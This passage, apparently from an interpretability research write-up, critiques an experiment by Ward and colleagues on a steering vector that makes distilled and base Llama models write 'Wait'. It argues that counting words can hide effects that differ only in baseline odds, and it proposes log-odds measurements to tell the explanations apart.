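A more serious problem is that counting words can hide an effect. Suppose the score of "Wait" in the toy model is r · h + b, where b is a constant, and training raised b without changing r, making "Wait" more likely everywhere. Suppose also that the chance of "Wait" at the start of a sentence is 0.001% in the base model and 2% in the distilled one. A vector that adds 6 to the score multiplies the odds by e⁶ ≈ 403 in both models, which raises the chance to about 0.4% in the base model and 89% in the distilled one. A count of "wait" would show almost no effect in the base model and a large one in the distilled model, even though the direction affects the score in the same way in both.

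Distillation may have mainly changed how readily the model writes "Wait". Ward and colleagues would then have seen much the same results, and this would also explain why random noise made the distilled model write "Wait" more often. Their experiment therefore doesn't establish that distillation changed how later layers respond to the direction.

Researchers could distinguish these explanations by measuring how much the vector changes the log-odds of "Wait" at the same positions in the same text in both models. A similar change in both would suggest a different baseline, while a change only in the distilled model would suggest a new use of the direction. Researchers could also start base Llama from a point where backtracking is less rare, such as partway through a trace written by the distilled model. If the vector still had no effect there, the prompt would be a much less plausible explanation.
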